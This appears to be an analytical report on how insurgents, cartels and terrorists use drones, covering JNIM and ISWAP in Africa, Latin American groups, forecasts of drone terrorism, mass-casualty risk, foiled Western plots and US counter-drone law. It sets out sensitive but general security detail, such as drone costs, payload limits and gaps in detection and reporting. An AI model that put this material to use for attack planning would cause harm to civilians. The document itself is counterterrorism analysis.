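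### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State affiliates in Africa

JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), uses drones more than any other insurgent group in West Africa. In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two improvised bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, the conflict monitor ACLED had counted 187 JNIM drone attacks, according to Corey-Boulet and colleagues.

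That total, built up over more than three years, equals two or three months of Islamic State's bombings at their peak. ACLED may miss attacks in remote areas, but the gap is large. JNIM has mostly used its drones to drop bombs, as Islamic State did, although analysts say it used many more one-way attack drones in 2026.

JNIM has also started to combine drones with other forces. In September 2026, one-way attack drones hit a drone base at Sévaré in central Mali, and allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) attributes the attack to JNIM. Later that month, JNIM ambushed a Malian and Russian convoy, first with drone strikes and then with fighters on the ground, as Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) describes.

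Any link between JNIM and Ukraine is only an inference. JNIM fought alongside the Ukrainian-trained FLA in an April 2026 assault, but Reuters could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the training. JNIM's first drone attack came ten months before the FLA's, so it probably did not get the idea from the FLA. The FLA or footage from Ukraine could still have helped JNIM with the one-way attack drones it adopted later.

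Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mainly around Lake Chad, has used attack drones much less. ACLED has counted 15 attacks since 2024, mostly in clashes with Nigeria's military. But armed drones played a key role when ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026). There is better evidence that ISWAP got its drone skills from the trainers sent from the Middle East than from Ukraine.

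Neither JNIM nor ISWAP has a known state sponsor, but both have rural areas where they can train and store equipment. The FLA said in April 2026 that it had retaken the city of Kidal.

### Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia

Mexican cartels were already dropping explosives from drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the war may have given them a chance to learn more advanced methods. In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian security services were investigating whether people with cartel links had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer units to learn to fly FPV drones. The investigation does not prove that any cartel gained skills this way.

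US Customs and Border Protection told Congress in December 2024 that it had recorded more than 6,900 drone flights near the Mexican border in six weeks. The figure includes flights of every kind, so it is a much better measure of how common drones have become there than of attacks.

Colombian authorities counted more than 100 drone attacks in 2024, many by groups that had rejected the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Many former Colombian soldiers have fought for Ukraine and could bring their skills home. A link between the war and the attacks is therefore plausible, but dropping explosives from consumer drones does not require training in Ukraine.

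The larger Mexican and Colombian groups have drug money and dominate some rural areas, so they need a state sponsor less than most insurgents do. Bendett counted Latin American cartels among the groups now using drones.

### How the forecast has held up

The CTC researchers' prediction about the speed of adoption has held up best. They expected more groups to adopt FPV drones, and in 2026 Hezbollah and insurgents in Mali were both using them in combat. But the trend had started before the forecast. Hezbollah was using FPV drones in 2023 and HTS in 2024, and the researchers said adoption was already under way.

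The evidence on scale is mixed. Hezbollah and JNIM have both increased their attacks, but the available counts do not put either above Islamic State's peak. There is also no good evidence that a non-state group has used a swarm. The researchers did not expect swarms soon and thought that groups would first use several drones under human control, as both armies in Ukraine do.

Drone range has changed least among groups that Iran does not supply. Rebels in Ethiopia reportedly used drones in an attack on the capital, Addis Ababa, in October 2026, but they would not have needed long-range drones if they launched from nearby.

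The researchers did not say how large or fast a change must be to count as a "burst", so whether this is one is partly a matter of definition. JNIM's record also fits a gradual build-up since 2023. The war in Ukraine is not the only possible cause, because consumer drones would have become cheaper and better without it. The strongest evidence for Ukraine's influence is Hezbollah's use of fibre-optic drones and the training the FLA describes.

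CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) similarly warned that America's enemies, "be they states, terrorists, or criminals", would use drones to attack US forces precisely. The study covers only the defence of US forces overseas. Its Middle East cases mostly involve groups that Iran had armed, such as the militias whose drone injured several American troops at al-Asad air base in Iraq in October 2023. Most of the drone attacks in Lebanon and the Sahel since then have also been on soldiers and military equipment, by groups with a sponsor or an area where they can operate fairly freely.

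## Whether terrorists could use these drones to kill many people at once

Most civilians, unlike soldiers, do not expect attacks, so a group that can hurt an army with drones might kill far more people in a city. A journalist who specialises in military drones made the fullest case for concern in CTC's journal in July 2025, a few weeks after Operation Spiderweb. He argued that almost anyone could now get the kind of weapon that had done so much damage in Ukraine. Sceptics accept that the drones are easy to buy but doubt that terrorists can arm enough of them, or that drones would kill more people than simpler weapons.

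### The case for concern

The journalist points out that an FPV drone typically costs less than $500 and a very good consumer quadcopter less than $2,500. But those prices cover only the aircraft, and he accepts that munitions tend to be the hardest part of a terrorist attack and that skilled bomb makers are scarce. He also argues that a drone can do harm without explosives, though he cites no case of one killing many people that way.

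His claims about defences are better supported. Fences and guards are meant to stop people and vehicles, not aircraft. In mid-2025 only four US federal departments had clear legal authority to stop drones, and in 2024 hundreds of unauthorised drones flew over American military installations without anyone bringing them down. The National Football League counted 2,845 unauthorised flights over its games in 2023, against 67 in the 2018 season, although better tracking explains some of the rise. These numbers show how easily a drone can enter restricted airspace, but they are little evidence of how many people want to use one for an attack.

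Autonomy could remove the need for skilled pilots, and the journalist thinks one person could in principle launch dozens of drones. But a small group would struggle to develop software that picks its own targets. The group would also need a munition for each armed drone, and autonomy does not make munitions any easier to get.

Drones might also attract people who are unwilling to die or go to prison for an attack, because the pilot can stay at a distance. But the authorities found a suspect in 82% of the drone attacks and plots in Western countries covered by van ’t Land's *Tussen mogelijkheid en realiteit* ("Between possibility and reality"), a June 2026 study from Leiden University. The share is probably lower for drone attacks in general, because most of these cases were plots that the security services had already discovered.

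The journalist's most ambitious prediction is that within a few years, groups around the world may be able to threaten the United States from their own countries. He expects long-range drones to come mainly from large organisations with access to Iranian technology, which fits the record so far.

### Limits on numbers and lethality

The two CTC researchers who forecast a new wave of drone terrorism still think it would be very hard for a group to sustain a large campaign without territory or another safe haven, a resilient supply chain or help from a state. But a patient group might save up drones for one large attack or a short series, and the researchers do not rule out a capable individual or small cell using several armed drones. For individuals, arming the drone remains the main hurdle, and trying to do so can alert investigators.

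Most of the obstacles to a long campaign matter less if a group only needs to carry out one successful attack. But the group would still have to keep its stockpile secret while it acquired munitions and practised, and each step would give the police a chance to find it.

Small drones also cannot carry much. Most commercial models can lift only 2–5 kg, according to *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026). An older article on HSToday, a US homeland security news site, put the limit for a typical hobby drone at just a pound or two, compared with several tons for a rented truck. It also cited the gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. He had a drone but used it only to scout one of the mosques beforehand. The article still described mass-casualty drone attacks as plausible.

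The comparison with guns and vehicles is persuasive if attackers only want to kill as many people as possible by the easiest means, but some have other aims. Dass thinks a drone attack could cause panic out of proportion to the physical harm, which might appeal to a group that wants publicity. Other attackers would have reasons to avoid drones. Van 't Land notes that many jihadists seek martyrdom and that some mass shooters want to die in the attack. A drone may look more attractive in countries with strict gun laws than in the United States, but those countries usually control explosives strictly too.

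### What two studies of terrorist drone use found

In 2025 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a US research centre, completed a one-year project on terrorist drone attacks for the Department of Homeland Security. Its researchers wrote three rapid reviews and then held a workshop with law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to *Defining the Logic and Risk of Terrorist UAS Attacks* (2025).

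One of these reviews, *The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems* by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, drew on academic studies and other reports on groups such as Islamic State and the Houthis, as well as information on incidents in the United States. They found that drones had so far helped terrorists strike precisely and cause disruption more than kill many people at once. Barriers to terrorist use included drones' limited lethality and the difficulty of getting munitions, but the team judged that factors helping terrorists, such as easy access and training, were outpacing the barriers, and expected terrorists to use drones more often. In *Risk Factors in Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025), the team added that attacks abroad had concentrated on strategic facilities and that none had been recorded in the United States.

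The review depends on the quality of the studies it draws on, and its "so far" means up to early 2025. Its finding about precision may reflect what groups chose to attack as well as what their drones could do. Another study, supported by NCITE and summarised by HSToday in *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*, found that terrorists' drone attacks were deadlier overall, even though cartels used drones against civilians more often.

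Van 't Land searched news reports from the European Union, the European Economic Area and the main English-speaking countries for incidents between 2010 and 2025 in which someone used or planned to use a drone to carry out or support an attack. He left out sightings where the pilot's intention was unknown, and smuggling unless it involved weapons for a possible attack.

He found 34 incidents, 12 of them in the United States. Of the 34, 22 never got beyond planning. The other 12 went ahead, and ten of them included a drone launch, but four of those ten attempts failed. In the remaining six, the drone did what its user wanted. These six were not necessarily armed attacks, because the study also covers reconnaissance and other support.

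There were eight incidents in 2024 and eight in 2025, up from about 1.3 a year between 2010 and 2023. The simplest explanation is a growing interest in drones, but with numbers this small, a few more informants or newspaper reports could account for part of the increase.

In 25 of the 34 incidents the attackers meant to use the drone as a weapon, and in 16 of those the authorities found explosives or the chemicals to make them. Van 't Land considers explosives the main obstacle to drone attacks in the West. His figures suggest that many plotters made some progress toward getting them but were caught anyway. Wherever he could tell how a plot was foiled, the security services had stopped it through intelligence work. He found none stopped by counter-drone equipment, although visible equipment may have deterred attackers who never came to public attention.

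Pilot error caused three of the four failures after launch, so autonomous software that made flying easier might have turned some of them into successes. It would not have helped the 22 plots that ended before anyone launched a drone.

Only seven of the incidents were aimed at ordinary civilians, while 13 were aimed at politicians, officials, government buildings or military bases. In all 18 cases where van 't Land could establish why the attackers chose a drone, they wanted to get past the target's security. He concludes that attackers see drones mainly as a way to reach well-guarded targets, and less as a way to kill large numbers of people.

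As van ’t Land acknowledges, the study can include only incidents that became public, and foiled plots are easier to find and explain than ones their planners quietly abandoned. Its agreement with the NCITE review is also weaker evidence than it seems, because van ’t Land relies heavily on work by Austin Doctor, the review's lead author, to explain why attacks are rare. The count of incidents, though, is independent of that work.

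### Whether Ukraine's results would carry over to cities

RUSI found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, but drones could be more dangerous to civilians than this suggests. The CTC journalist cites reports that jamming brings down more than half of FPV drones, many of them jammed by their own side. If jamming stops about half of the drones launched, the share reaching their targets without it would rise from 20–40% to as much as 70–90%. This is a crude upper limit, since some jammed drones would have missed anyway, and it applies to trained Ukrainian crews. Soldiers also spread out, dig in and watch the sky, which people in a peaceful city do not do.

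The damage drones have done in Ukraine, taken alone, overstates what terrorists could do with them. By Ukraine's count, drones had caused 302,000 Russian casualties by 25 October 2026. If the country built 8–9 million FPV drones over the year at a steady rate, it made between 20 and 25 for every casualty. This ratio is not a kill rate, because crews did not fly all of the drones and aimed many at vehicles, and other kinds of drone caused some of the casualties. But it shows that the total depends on a number of drones no terrorist group could approach. Terrorists would also lack the military support that Ukrainian crews have.

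Russian attacks on civilians in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city close to the front, are a more direct test. In *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026), a researcher who is building a database of such attacks describes videos from August 2026 of drones pursuing individual men at a market. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians in the Kherson area since July 2024. Civilians are easy to hit, and the attacks have made ordinary life there terrifying. But an army with trained pilots and a large supply of drones took about ten months to kill that many people, mostly a few at a time. Kherson is an imperfect comparison because its residents have learned to take cover and avoid open places.

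### The deadliest attacks and the foiled plots

Forces other than recognised governments have already killed many people with drones. On 5 October 2023, drones attacked a military academy graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, attended by cadets' families. Syria's health ministry reported 89 deaths, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted more than 120. Nobody claimed the attack. The Syrian government blamed foreign-backed terrorists, and suspicion fell on Islamist groups in north-west Syria. It remains unclear where the drones came from.

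In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, have repeatedly been accused of killing civilians with drones. Local rescuers and doctors blamed the RSF for a strike on a mosque in El Fasher that killed more than 70 people in September 2025. That December, strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi killed 114 people, including 63 children, according to the World Health Organization. Sudanese officials and a doctors' network blamed the RSF. The group has Chinese-made military drones, and investigators have traced some of its weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it.

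These attacks show that drones can cause mass casualties, but they are weaker evidence of what a terrorist cell could do with shop-bought drones. The RSF controls large parts of Sudan and can fly aircraft that carry far more than a quadcopter can. The Homs attack is harder to dismiss because neither the attackers nor the drones have been conclusively identified, but the main suspects also held territory and had years of combat experience.

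Greenwood writes that attacks on civilians with small, cheap drones have become far more common since early 2024. Most examples come from wars. In the West, most recorded cases are still failed plots.

The plots Dass describes differ in their targets and in how drones were used. In October 2025 Belgian authorities uncovered an alleged plan to attack Prime Minister Bart De Wever and other politicians with a drone. In September 2025 an American pleaded guilty to planning a drone attack on a power station in Tennessee. A member of the Michigan National Guard allegedly used a drone to watch a US military base while planning a shooting. Dass sees a growing intention to use drones, helped by instructions that Islamic State supporters have circulated since 2024.

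The alleged plot closest to a mass-casualty drone attack came in June 2026. According to sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026), US authorities arrested at least five people over a plan to attack a martial arts show with about 4,300 spectators. The plan allegedly involved snipers as well as explosive drones. Anonymous officials described it as sophisticated and meant to cause mass casualties, but plots described by officials soon after an arrest can look less advanced in court. The show went ahead without incident.

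Similar plans have appeared outside the West. In August 2026, Kuwait arrested a man it accused of building a drone for an Islamic State attack on vital infrastructure (Mostafa, 2026, *Kuwait foils 'ISIS plot' targeting vital infrastructure and arrests suspect*).

In March 2025 the CTC researchers wrote that no terrorist drone attack had succeeded in the United States or any other Western country. That appears to have remained true up to early December 2026, at least for attacks that killed or injured people. In 2019 an American used a drone to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house, but this was not terrorism because he was pursuing a personal grievance.

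Van ’t Land also describes an attack in Russia in which someone targeted a wealthy businessman with an FPV drone. The authorities suspect a veteran of the war in Ukraine. If they are right, the case supports the fear that veterans will bring their skills home, but the attacker was trying to kill one particular person.

### Civilian defences and the law

On 13 October 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US non-profit organisation, held a three-hour exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota, to test how local, state and federal officials could respond to a large drone attack on a fictional town. The organisers decided in advance that the attack would kill people and cause a power cut, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely or how deadly such an attack would be.

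Detection was a basic problem. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* reports that the organisers concluded that, without detection, officials cannot tell whether a reported sighting is a drone at all, let alone a hostile one. Authorities had no map of normal drone traffic to compare with what they were seeing and were unsure which detection methods the law allowed. The organisers wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to produce such a map and share it with state and local officials.

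Poor reporting makes this worse. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, found that people often report drone incidents to local police, who may close a case as soon as they open it without confirming that anyone has told the FAA. As a result, the military commands that defend US territory often do not hear about incidents and cannot track trends.

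When the organisers published their findings in December 2025, Congress was still debating whether to let trained state and local officers stop drones. The annual defence act for 2026 has since extended counter-drone powers to state and local police, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, an analysis from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS thinks protecting the 2026 football World Cup was part of the reason. The change partly addresses the CTC journalist's complaint that so few American agencies could legally act.

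Police still need equipment and training to use their new powers. A $500 million federal programme helps state and local authorities pay for counter-drone work, and a separate $625 million World Cup programme could fund detection equipment in the 11 host states. The exercise's organisers wanted more money and wider coverage. CIS found that significant gaps remain at large public gatherings.

Even well-equipped forces do not always learn who was flying the drones. The US military used counter-drone technology to repel drones at a British air base in November 2026, according to Arab News' *US military repelled drones at UK air base this month, FT reports* (2026), but neither American nor British personnel recovered them. Suspicion fell on Iran, so terrorists were probably not responsible.

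In September 2026, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that the gap between the drone threat and the response "remains unaddressed", according to Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026). This overstates the gap, given the new police powers and funding. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Five Lessons from a Cross Border Drone Attack Exercise* reports that a second exercise, held in Detroit in 2026 with more than 80 participants from the United States and Canada, also showed that much work remained.
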